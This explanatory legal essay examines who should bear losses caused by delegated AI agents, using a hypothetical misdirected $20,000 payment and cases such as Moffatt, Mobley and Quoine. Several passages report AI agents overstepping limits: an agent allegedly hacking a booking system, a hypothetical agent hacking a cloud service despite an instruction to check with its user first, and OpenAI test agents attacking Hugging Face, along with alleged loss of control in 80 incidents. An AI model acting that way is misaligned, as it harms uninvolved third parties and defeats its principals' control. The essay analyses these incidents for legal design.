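# Designing default liability rules for harms caused by delegated AI agents

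## AI agents, the parties behind them, and what a default rule does

An AI agent is a software system, usually with a large language model at its core, that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The user sets a goal, and the agent plans the steps and takes them using the accounts and tools the user has connected. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots. A delegated AI agent acts for someone, such as by paying a bill or deleting a file, without that person approving each step. When one of those actions causes a loss, several companies have usually contributed to it, and the contracts between them rarely contain a term on who pays. The law then has to supply the missing term, which lawyers call a default rule.

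In a hypothetical case, a small joinery firm subscribes to a bookkeeping agent that can read its email, edit its ledger and send money from its bank account. The agent has standing permission to pay any supplier's invoice that matches an order. The firm owes its timber merchant $20,000, and a message that appears to come from the merchant gives new bank details. The agent updates the record and pays the new account, which belongs to a thief who empties it the same afternoon. The merchant, still unpaid, asks for its money. Unless somebody finds the thief, one of the other parties will bear the $20,000 loss.

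| Role | Who it is | In the joinery firm's case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trains the underlying model | The AI laboratory whose model reads the emails |
| Deployer | The business that builds the model into an agent, sets its permissions and offers or runs it | The accounting-software company |
| Platform | A service through which the agent acts, such as a marketplace, bank or website | The bank that sends the payment |
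| User | The person or firm that gives the agent its task | The joinery firm |
| Stranger | A person whom the agent harms and who has no contract with anyone in the chain | Nobody so far |

The timber merchant is not a stranger, because it has a contract with the joinery firm. But if the agent, while trying to trace the money, sent an accusation of fraud to the employer of an innocent man who shares the thief's name, that man would be a stranger. Some real cases are harder to classify. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class; the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. That customer had no dealings with the agent's user or maker, but presumably had a booking with the studio, and the terms of that booking could affect whether the customer counts as a stranger.

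One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains the models behind its Dots assistant and also runs the assistant, so it is both developer and deployer. A business that builds its own bookkeeping agent on a freely available model is both deployer and user. Some companies may not fit the table well. For example, Axios counts the cloud provider that hosts a model among those who might share responsibility.

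### What agents on sale in late 2026 may do

OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It operated a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, and could order groceries or book a flight. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, which take on continuing jobs and work on them after the user closes the app. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. At first a personal account needed the $100-a-month plan, but on December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month.

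A Dot's permission to spend is narrower than that list suggests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase through the company's digital wallet requires a security check. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, though OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Refunds work similarly. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its owner bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner agrees. So a Dot is a delegated agent while it searches and compares, but when it buys something, it is closer to an assistant that prepares the purchase for the user to approve.

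Customers also set some of the limits. OpenAI's help pages for workspace administrators list several permission levels for connected apps. At the most cautious level, ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything, while a looser level lets it approve low-risk actions automatically.

Business payments have moved closer to the joinery firm's arrangement. In October 2026 Visa began a pilot with two billing companies, BILL and Billtrust, in which BILL's agent pays invoices on a customer's behalf. *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (Business Standard, 2026) describes these payments as needing no human authentication. That is accurate at the moment of payment, but the buyer has already approved the invoices (Bramwell, 2026, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*). The joinery firm delegated more, giving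 one standing instruction and reviewing nothing afterwards.

Platforms differ in how they treat these agents. Billtrust verifies BILL's agent before letting it into a supplier's payment portal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026), while agents from Melio, another payments company, use suppliers' existing billing systems with no new enrollment. Some retailers ban agents. Businesses are also cautious about letting AI make payments. In a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size firms that PYMNTS reports, 31% wanted AI from their financial institution to track expenses and bills, and 21% wanted it to pay bills.

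### What bearing the loss can mean

A rule that makes the deployer liable for the $20,000 could use either a negligence or a strict liability standard. Under negligence, a party is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the joinery firm would have to prove that the accounting-software company was careless, for instance by letting its agent accept new bank details from an email without any check. Under strict liability, the company would be liable even if it had taken care, as long as the agent made the payment and the payment caused the loss. Axios calls the choice between these two standards a core dispute over AI companies' responsibility for their agents.

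Losses can also move between parties after the first payment. An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's liability, such as the deployer's promise to pay claims that third parties bring against a customer over the agent's mistakes. Recourse is the right of a party that has paid a victim to recover from others in the chain. If the bank refunds the joinery firm, for example, the bank bears the loss unless it has recourse against the deployer.

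### Default rules and mandatory rules

A default rule is a legal rule that applies unless the parties agree otherwise. A mandatory rule, called "immutable" in older writing, is one that no agreement can change. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in almost every American state, contains both. If a buyer and seller don't specify a place of delivery, the code makes it the seller's place of business, but they can agree on a different place. They cannot agree to drop the duty of good faith.

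Some default always applies, even where legislatures and courts have never considered the question or have declined to act. If the law gives the joinery firm no claim against anybody, the firm bears the $20,000 loss, so the default favors the deployer, the developer and the bank.

Contracting parties can change a default rule only for themselves. The deployer and the joinery firm can agree to reallocate losses between them, but their contract cannot remove the claim of the man the agent falsely accused, because he did not agree to it.

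### Why contracts have gaps

A default rule applies only where the contract is incomplete. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), a founding paper of the economic theory of default rules, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner distinguished two reasons why parties leave gaps.

A contract term is worth writing only if *p* × *g* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the cost of drafting the term, *p* is the chance that the event it covers will happen, and *g* is what a clear term would save the parties if it did. Suppose a lawyer charges $1,500 for a clause on misdirected payments, the chance of such a payment during the contract is 1%, and the clause would save $15,000 in legal fees and argument. The expected saving is $150, so two sensible parties would leave the clause out.

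That reasoning fits a contract between two small firms better than it fits a subscription. For a deployer with 50,000 customers on one standard form, the same $1,500 comes to three cents a customer. If the form still has no such clause, the difficulty of foreseeing what to write about is a better explanation than the lawyer's bill. Kolt discusses the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform it likes, whether and how often it must report back, and whether it can pass part of the job to other agents. A drafter could spend weeks on such questions and still miss the one that later leads to a lawsuit.

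The other reason is strategic. A party that knows more than its counterpart may keep quiet to keep its advantage. Suppose the accounting-software company knows from its tests how often its agent pays the wrong account. Offering a clause on such errors would invite the customer to ask for the figure, and a rival that never raised the matter might look safer. Customers may also withhold information. A firm that pays unusually large invoices is expensive to protect, and if it asks for special protection, it reveals this and may face a higher fee. It may prefer to say nothing and pay the same fee as everyone else.

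The appropriate default depends on why the contract has a gap. If the parties omitted a term because of drafting costs, the law can save them money by supplying the term they would have written. Supplying that term may reward a party that caused the gap by concealing information, so some theorists favor a "penalty default" in such cases, a term unwelcome enough to make that party disclose what it knows.

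### Why the starting rule matters at all

Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) gives a well-known argument that the choice of liability rule should not affect whether harm is prevented. In its example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighboring farmer's land. Four steers destroy $10 worth of crops a year, and a fence costs $9 a year. If the rancher must pay for the crops, the rancher puts up the fence because it costs less than the damage. If the farmer has no claim, the farmer puts it up for the same reason. The fence is built under either rule, and the law only determines who pays for it.

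Bargaining matters when one side can prevent the harm more cheaply than the other. Suppose that checking changed bank details would prevent an expected yearly loss of *L*, and that the check would cost the deployer *d* and the user *u*, where *d* < *u* < *L*. If the deployer is liable, it runs the check and, in a competitive market, adds about *d* to its fee. If the user is liable, the user does better to pay the deployer an amount between *d* and *u* to run the check than to run it at cost *u*, and the deployer gains by accepting. Competition among deployers pushes that amount down towards *d*. Under both rules, the deployer runs the check and the user pays about *d* for it.

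The argument assumes that bargaining costs nothing and that the parties know the risks. Coase did not believe these conditions held in the real world, and much of his 1960 paper concerns what happens when they do not. Neither condition holds well for delegated agents.

Bargaining over liability is often impractical. A Dots subscriber on the cheaper plan pays $240 a year, which is less than many commercial lawyers charge for an hour, and OpenAI could not negotiate individually with the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week. Users can adjust the agent's permissions, and Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes plans for spending caps and lists of permitted merchants. Those controls let a user make a loss smaller or less likely, but they don't let the user negotiate who bears it. The joinery firm has contracts with the deployer and the bank but none with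 the developer, so any bargain with the developer would have to go through another party's contracts. A stranger cannot bargain even in principle, because nobody knows who the stranger is until the harm has happened.

Information is even scarcer, since the joinery firm cannot see how often the agent errs and the deployer may not know how large the firm's invoices are. Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring will close such gaps when agents make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. The cause of a problem is not always clear afterwards either. A Visa executive, speaking to Fortune (2026), raised the case where the buyer's intention and the merchant's processing were both in order but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". Visa is changing the data it captures to prevent this. Until the parties have access to such records, they would be bargaining over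 a risk that none of them can measure.

Visa, BILL and Billtrust come much closer to Coase's conditions. They are established companies that designed their pilot together, and they can afford to negotiate over who pays for a misdirected invoice, so the default rule may matter little to them. It probably does determine who pays when a software company deals with a nine-person joinery firm, because neither side is likely to negotiate a different rule.

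A court or legislature therefore has to choose the default rule on the assumption that many people will be left with it. It must decide how the developer, deployer, platform and user should share a loss caused by a delegated AI agent when they have agreed nothing about it, and what they should have to do if they want a different division.

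## Finding the rule that applies now

To find the current default for the joinery firm's $20,000 loss, a lawyer would look for a rule that shifts the loss to someone else. Agency law determines whose act the payment was, negligence law could make a careless company pay, and product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products.

The lawyer would also look for implied terms, which courts read into a contract even if it doesn't state them. English law, for example, treats a business that supplies a service as having promised to use reasonable care and skill, and many American states have a similar rule. A contract that never mentions misdirected payments may still give the joinery firm a claim, but only if the firm can prove that the accounting-software company was careless.

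### Agency law and software

Agency law covers people who act for others. When a principal, such as a company, authorizes an agent, such as a purchasing manager, to make deals, those deals bind the company. The manager has actual authority to do whatever she reasonably believes, based on the company's words and conduct, that the company wants her to do. She has apparent authority if the company's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that she may act for it. Suppose the company makes her head of purchasing but privately forbids orders above $5,000. If she orders $9,000 of timber from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit, she lacks actual authority, but the company must still pay because she has apparent authority.

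An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law that American courts often follow, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, its user faces the same consequences as if any other tool had malfunctioned. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) also starts from the position that AI agents are not legal persons. This discussion paper from Singapore's technology and media regulator summarizes meetings of more than 20 members of the country's legal community.

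The difference matters because a human agent can be sued. If the purchasing manager disobeys her instructions, the company can claim damages from her, and so may a supplier she misled about her authority. An AI agent has no assets and cannot be sued, so the loss falls on its user or the outsider unless one of them has a claim against another company in the chain.

The joinery firm's own tool sent the money under the firm's standing instruction. Paying a thief does not discharge the debt to the timber merchant, so the firm still owes $20,000, though payment law sometimes requires a bank to refund an unauthorized transfer. The firm would usually have to pay for an unwanted purchase too, because electronic-transactions statutes already allow a program to make a binding contract that no human has reviewed, and the seller sees only an order from the firm's account.

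A buyer may escape a contract if the seller knew that the order was a mistake, but this rule is hard to apply when software acts for both sides. IMDA discusses *Quoine v B2C2*, in which a technical failure at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused a trading firm's program to sell Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to reverse the trades, but in 2020 a majority of Singapore's highest court held that they were binding. The majority considered the programmer's state of mind at the time of writing the trading firm's program, and the programmer had not known of the mistake. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have seen the price as anything but a gross error.

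The program in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, so its programmer had chosen what it would do. An AI agent may do things that neither its programmer nor its user contemplated, and it is unclear whether a court would still consider what the programmer knew.

### Objective standards for software without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that today's AI programs do not have intentions in the way that people do, so a company might escape liability under such rules by using software for a job that an employee used to do. For example, an American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A language model that falsely accuses someone of bribery may have no such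 state of mind.

One proposed solution is to judge AI by objective standards. A court could presume that the program intended the foreseeable consequences of what it did, as courts sometimes do with people. Or it could ignore intention and ask whether the conduct met a standard such as reasonable care. Either way, the people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would be responsible, and nobody could lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

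This is a proposal, and it is easier to apply to some errors than to others. A bookkeeper who accepted new bank details from an email without telephoning the merchant would look careless, and so would a company whose software did the same. But software that avoids common bookkeeping mistakes can still make one that no bookkeeper would. It isn't clear whether a court should judge that error alone or the software's whole record. IMDA also notes that if trades could be undone on this basis, businesses could not be sure that a contract was binding until a court had decided what was commercially reasonable.

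### Negligence

Negligence law already uses an objective standard. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position, and so caused a loss of a foreseeable type.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is a negligence case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's website chatbot had advised that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. The answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

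Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

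*Moffatt* supports making a deployer pay when its chatbot misinforms a customer, but it is a weak precedent. Business Law Today points out that the decision came from a tribunal rather than a court and does not bind courts. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never decided whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline. The chatbot also only gave advice, and Moffatt bought the tickets.

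Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The tribunal found the airline careless because the chatbot's answer was wrong and the airline didn't explain why customers should have to check one page of its website against another. If courts reason this way about agents, negligence will come close to strict liability for deployers.

Moffatt's loss was purely financial, meaning it did not result from injury or property damage. American courts generally reject negligence claims for such losses, though they make exceptions, including one for careless misstatements like the chatbot's. The joinery firm's loss is also purely financial. Because the firm has a contract with the accounting-software company, many American courts would expect it to sue for breach of contract rather than negligence. Someone without a contract cannot do so and may have no claim at all.

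#### What counts as careless

*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) describes the Learned Hand test, under which a party is negligent only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm. In an invented example, a telephone call to confirm new bank details costs $2, one change of details in 5,000 is fraudulent, and each fraud costs $20,000. The expected loss is $4 per change, so omitting the call is negligent. If only one change in 20,000 were fraudulent, the expected loss would be $1, and omitting the call would not be negligent. The joinery firm would then bear the $20,000 loss even though a call would have prevented the payment.

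Proving what went wrong may be harder than the arithmetic. An error could come from careless development, or it could be the kind that even a good system sometimes makes, and the developer usually has the evidence. Herbosch suggests a method from medical malpractice, in which the victim recovers the loss multiplied by the probability that carelessness caused it. If there were a 60% chance that the developer's poor testing caused the misdirected payment, the joinery firm would receive $12,000. Some members of IMDA's group thought courts could manage the problem of proof with existing rules on shared fault and evidence, while others thought claimants could find it nearly impossible to trace an error to its source.

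#### Harm that nobody foresaw

An agent's unpredictability does not automatically excuse the companies behind it. A company can be liable if the type of harm was foreseeable, even if the way it happened was not. In an example from IMDA, a company uses a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that the agent might cause financial losses. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that deployers ought to know about this kind of harm because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published.

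A longer hypothetical in the IMDA paper resembles the Australian fitness-class case. Alice tells her agent to check with her before doing anything high-impact, then tells it to book a popular class when places open at midnight. The agent needs a document with her card details, but the cloud service that stores it is down for maintenance. The agent hacks the service, which prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and thieves use them to steal some of the customers' identities. According to its written reasoning, the agent recognized the hack as high-impact but went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

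The group doubted that the company that built the agent owed a duty to the cloud service or its customers, because such a duty might be owed to the whole world. Hacking also seemed an abnormal escalation for a personal assistant, so a court might find the losses too remote. Everyone in the chain might also have taken reasonable care, in which case nobody was negligent and the cloud service and its customers would bear their own losses. Most of the group thought the common law could deal with many agent cases, but they left open who should bear losses like these.

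#### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out a version of Air Canada's argument, but it does not make anyone liable who would not otherwise be. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

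In the joinery case, the accounting-software company could not avoid liability by arguing that its agent accepted the new bank details on its own. It could argue that the forged email would have fooled any reasonable check, or that the firm was careless to allow payments without review. Colorado has a separate rule on sharing fault. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, may help show which safeguards are adequate.

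### When a software company is its customer's agent

A company that supplies software can be a legal agent, although the software itself cannot. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

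Federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent, because employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way. She let the disparate impact claims proceed. Those claims concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent, so the case is proceeding under the kind of objective standard that Ayres and Balkin recommend.

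Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends the ruling under the common-law test, which requires an agent to be subject to its principal's control. Chang argues that employers control Workday's software, even though they cannot see how it ranks people, because they can reconfigure it, override it or cancel the contract, and a right of control is enough even if nobody uses it. This reading makes the control test easy to meet, since almost any customer can cancel a subscription.

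Chang therefore relies on a second test, under which the software company is an agent if it makes the decision in practice. A company meets this test if recruiters almost never override its recommendations. A company that only supplies a searchable database is not an agent, and neither is a developer that publishes a model for employers to run themselves.

The case is still far from a final judgment. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that in June 2026 she held that under California law Workday would be liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers were liable. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page reports that she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims the following month.

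Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim and that Workday asked the judge on November 10 to break up the group. Workday argues that recruiters make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these applicants. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

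Even a complete victory for Mobley would not help the joinery firm much. His claims depend on employment statutes that expressly cover agents, and no similar statute makes a software company liable for a misdirected payment.

### Product liability

American product liability law is less strict than its reputation. As Herbosch explains, a manufacturer is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a faulty sensor. But most AI errors come from training, which courts usually treat as part of the design. A design is defective only if the manufacturer could reasonably have made it safer, so the claimant must prove something close to negligence. Herbosch would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. Manufacturers must also warn users of risks, although useful warnings are hard to write for complex systems.

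American courts also disagree about when software is a product, and product liability does not usually cover purely financial losses. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty, among other grounds. Its definition of harm includes financial injury. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

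#### The revised EU directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. It classes software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. It defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, has it made and sells it under their own name, or develops it for their own use. The accounting-software company is therefore the manufacturer of the bookkeeping agent, and the AI laboratory is the manufacturer of a component, the model.

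If both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from an importer or, in some cases, an online platform. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

Liability under the directive is strict, but the product must be defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. One careless-looking action by an agent does not automatically prove a defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely.

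The directive covers a limited set of losses:

- Death and personal injury, including medically recognized harm to mental health.
- Damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes.
- Destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes.

A consumer whose defective agent deletes family photographs could therefore have a claim, but the joinery firm does not, because the directive compensates only natural persons. Its preamble also excludes purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination, unless they come with a listed type of damage. The man the agent falsely accused of fraud could claim for diagnosed depression, but not for damage to his reputation alone. The directive leaves these other losses to national law, which varies. French law, for example, compensates purely financial loss much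 more readily than German law.

No contract can exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so this part of the directive is mandatory. Companies in the chain have more freedom among themselves. National law governs recourse between them, according to the European Parliament's summary. In the one waiver the directive expressly allows, a manufacturer that builds in software from a micro or small enterprise can agree not to pursue that enterprise if the software proves defective. The directive has no equivalent provision for a large AI laboratory, so national contract law determines whether the accounting-software company could waive recourse against one.

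The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims bring negligence claims. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The proposal could have helped companies, and people with purely financial losses, wherever national law already gave them a negligence claim. These claimants still have to prove causation under ordinary national rules.

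### Moving liability as autonomy rises

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides a model for changing who is liable when software takes over a task. Under the Act, a self-driving vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone watching it in order to intervene immediately. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offenses such as speeding, and a government-authorized company is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle signals the person to take over, responsibility returns to that person after a transition period.

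An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the victims without proof of fault and can then recover from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. IMDA's group discussed a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which one company would pay first and then seek contributions. Some members liked it because it would spare victims a technical dispute about causes. Others worried about open-ended liability and about treating careful and careless companies alike.

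A similar rule for agents could leave the user responsible for a payment they reviewed and approved, but move the loss to the deployer when the agent paid under a standing instruction. This boundary would be harder to administer than the one for cars, because the government authorizes a car's self-driving feature before anyone uses it, whereas an agent's user can change its permissions in seconds. Drivers must also have insurance, which most users of AI agents are not required to have.

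### Who bears each loss now

The table assumes that the parties' contract does not allocate the loss.

| Loss | Who bears it now | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted payment or purchase within the agent's permissions | The user | The agent is the user's tool. The user may recover from a careless deployer or, under payment law, from a bank |
| A purchase that contradicts the user's instructions | Usually the user | The seller may bear it if it knew of the mistake |
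| A customer's loss from a business's inaccurate chatbot | The business, as deployer | *Moffatt*, which does not bind courts |
| Discriminatory screening of a job applicant | The employer, and possibly the software company | *Mobley*, still undecided |
| Injury or property damage in the United States | The victim, unless someone was careless or the product was defective | Negligence and product liability |
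| Injury, or damage to a consumer's property or data, in the EU | The manufacturer, which may be the developer, the deployer or both | The product must be defective and new to the market after December 9, 2026 |
| A stranger's purely financial loss | Usually the stranger | Exceptions vary by country and type of claim |
| Harm that occurs although everyone took reasonable care | The victim, unless strict liability applies | Negligence requires fault |
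| Injury by a self-driving car in Britain | The car's insurer | The insurer can seek recourse from whoever was responsible |

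## Separating harms to strangers from losses between contracting parties

Under present law, a stranger who loses money because of someone else's agent usually bears the loss. A legislature could make the deployer liable instead, but this would achieve little if the deployer and its customer could cancel the rule by contract, because both would have a reason to.

Suppose a bookkeeping agent causes strangers an average of $5 of harm per customer each year, and a $2 check would prevent all of it. A deployer liable for that harm would run the check and add $2 to its fee. If its contract with the customer could cancel that liability, the deployer would skip the check and charge $2 less. The customer would accept, even though saving $2 this way exposes strangers to $5 of harm.

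When a deployer and a customer replace a default rule, their agreement is some evidence that both gain, but it is no evidence of how the change affects anyone else.

### Two grounds for a mandatory rule

Ayres and Gertner's 1989 paper gives a test for when contract rules should be mandatory. Under that test, the law should restrict what people can agree to if their contracts would do harm because someone outside the contract, or one of the parties, cannot protect themselves. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and protecting a party from its own contract is usually called paternalism. According to Ayres and Gertner, scholars mostly accept the test but disagree about where it applies.

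Harm to outsiders is the easier ground to apply to agents. It covers the man whom the joinery firm's agent falsely accused of fraud and the cloud service that Alice's agent hacked. Neither could have refused the risk or charged for accepting it. This ground justifies only the rule that other people's contracts should not reduce a stranger's claim. A mandatory rule can use either negligence or strict liability, so whether the stranger should have to prove carelessness is a separate question.

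Paternalism is harder to apply as a reason for a mandatory rule. A person who pays $20 a month for an agent cannot measure its error rate or negotiate its terms, which is a reason to guarantee some protection. But if covering unwanted purchases added $6 a month to the price, a subscriber who never lets the agent spend anything would pay for cover they did not need. The case for a mandatory rule is therefore stronger for serious injuries, which few people would knowingly risk for a small discount, than for an unwanted $40 purchase.

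The Uniform Commercial Code similarly presumes that a term limiting damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, but makes no such presumption about commercial losses. The joinery firm's loss is commercial, yet a nine-person firm has about as little bargaining power over a software subscription as a consumer does.

### What the victim can claim and what the companies can rearrange

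A stranger's claim should not depend on contracts the stranger never saw, so the mandatory rule has to fix whom the stranger can sue, what they must prove and how much they can recover. After someone has paid, the remaining dispute is among companies that can contract with one another, and neither ground for a mandatory rule normally applies to them. A default rule can divide the cost among the companies through recourse, and they can replace that division with their own.

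In an invented example, the man loses his job because of the false accusation, and a court values his loss at $100,000. The mandatory rule lets him claim the full amount from either the deployer or the developer. The default rule for recourse assigns 60% of the cost to the deployer and 40% to the developer. He sues the deployer, which pays him $100,000 and recovers $40,000 from the developer. The table shows how different contracts between the two companies would change the result.

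| Term in the companies' contract | The man receives | The deployer bears | The developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| The deployer indemnifies the developer in full | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| The developer indemnifies the deployer in full | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| The deployer indemnifies the developer for up to $25,000 | $100,000 | $85,000 | $15,000 |
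| "Neither company is liable to outsiders" | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

The last term has no effect, because the man did not agree to it and it does not provide for recourse. The indemnities work whichever company he sues. If the man sues the developer and the deployer has indemnified it in full, the developer pays him $100,000 and recovers all of it from the deployer. If the deployer is insolvent, the developer is left with the cost, but the man keeps his money.

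Companies would normally charge for these promises. If one customer in 10,000 caused such a loss each year, taking over the deployer's $60,000 share would cost the developer an average of $6 per customer per year. Even companies cannot always shift losses by contract, since courts often refuse to enforce an indemnity for deliberate wrongdoing.

Letting a deployer recover damages from its users requires more caution. Its standard terms might require every user to indemnify it against outsiders' claims. The falsely accused man would still receive his $100,000, but a $20-a-month subscriber could have to pay all of it. Because the man is compensated either way, any objection to the term has to rest on protecting the user.

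### California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models compromised the platform's systems. The attack reached five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers. Neither Hugging Face nor its customers had agreed to take part in the tests or bear their risks.

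Hugging Face had no negotiated remedy. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release full records of the agents' activity and to commit $100 million of computing power to cyber defense research. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026) appeared on July 27.

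California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains two claims. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares.

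California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, that the attack was foreseeable, and that the company misled the public about its precautions. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but publicly disclosed only 27. These remain allegations. California also makes the externality argument that businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

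OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI took the problem seriously, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep working with the attorney general's office. In a statement reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company added that it had notified affected organizations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems. OpenAI has also said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

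The attorney general wants the court to order four things:

- An end to the alleged unlawful practices and the alleged nuisance.
- Civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.
- Restitution of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained.
- Surrender of any profits from the alleged violations.

None of these is ordinary compensation for Hugging Face. California courts generally treat restitution under the Unfair Competition Law as the return of what a defendant took from someone, so it would probably not cover the cost of investigating and repairing a breach. The penalties go to public authorities, and their size depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, the total would be $400,000. Counting a violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement could make the total far larger.

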